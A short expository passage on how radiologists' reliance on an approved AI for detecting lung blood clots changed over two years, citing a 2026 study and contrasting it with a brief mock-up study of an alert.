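Doctors' reliance on the AI can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an approved AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less careful, and the falling rate alone doesn't show which. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots while others accepted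 nearly all of them, so the same warning could have very different effects on two people in one department. The physicians in the mock-up study saw the novelty alert twice in a session of about 50 minutes, which is too short to show how they would treat it after a year.
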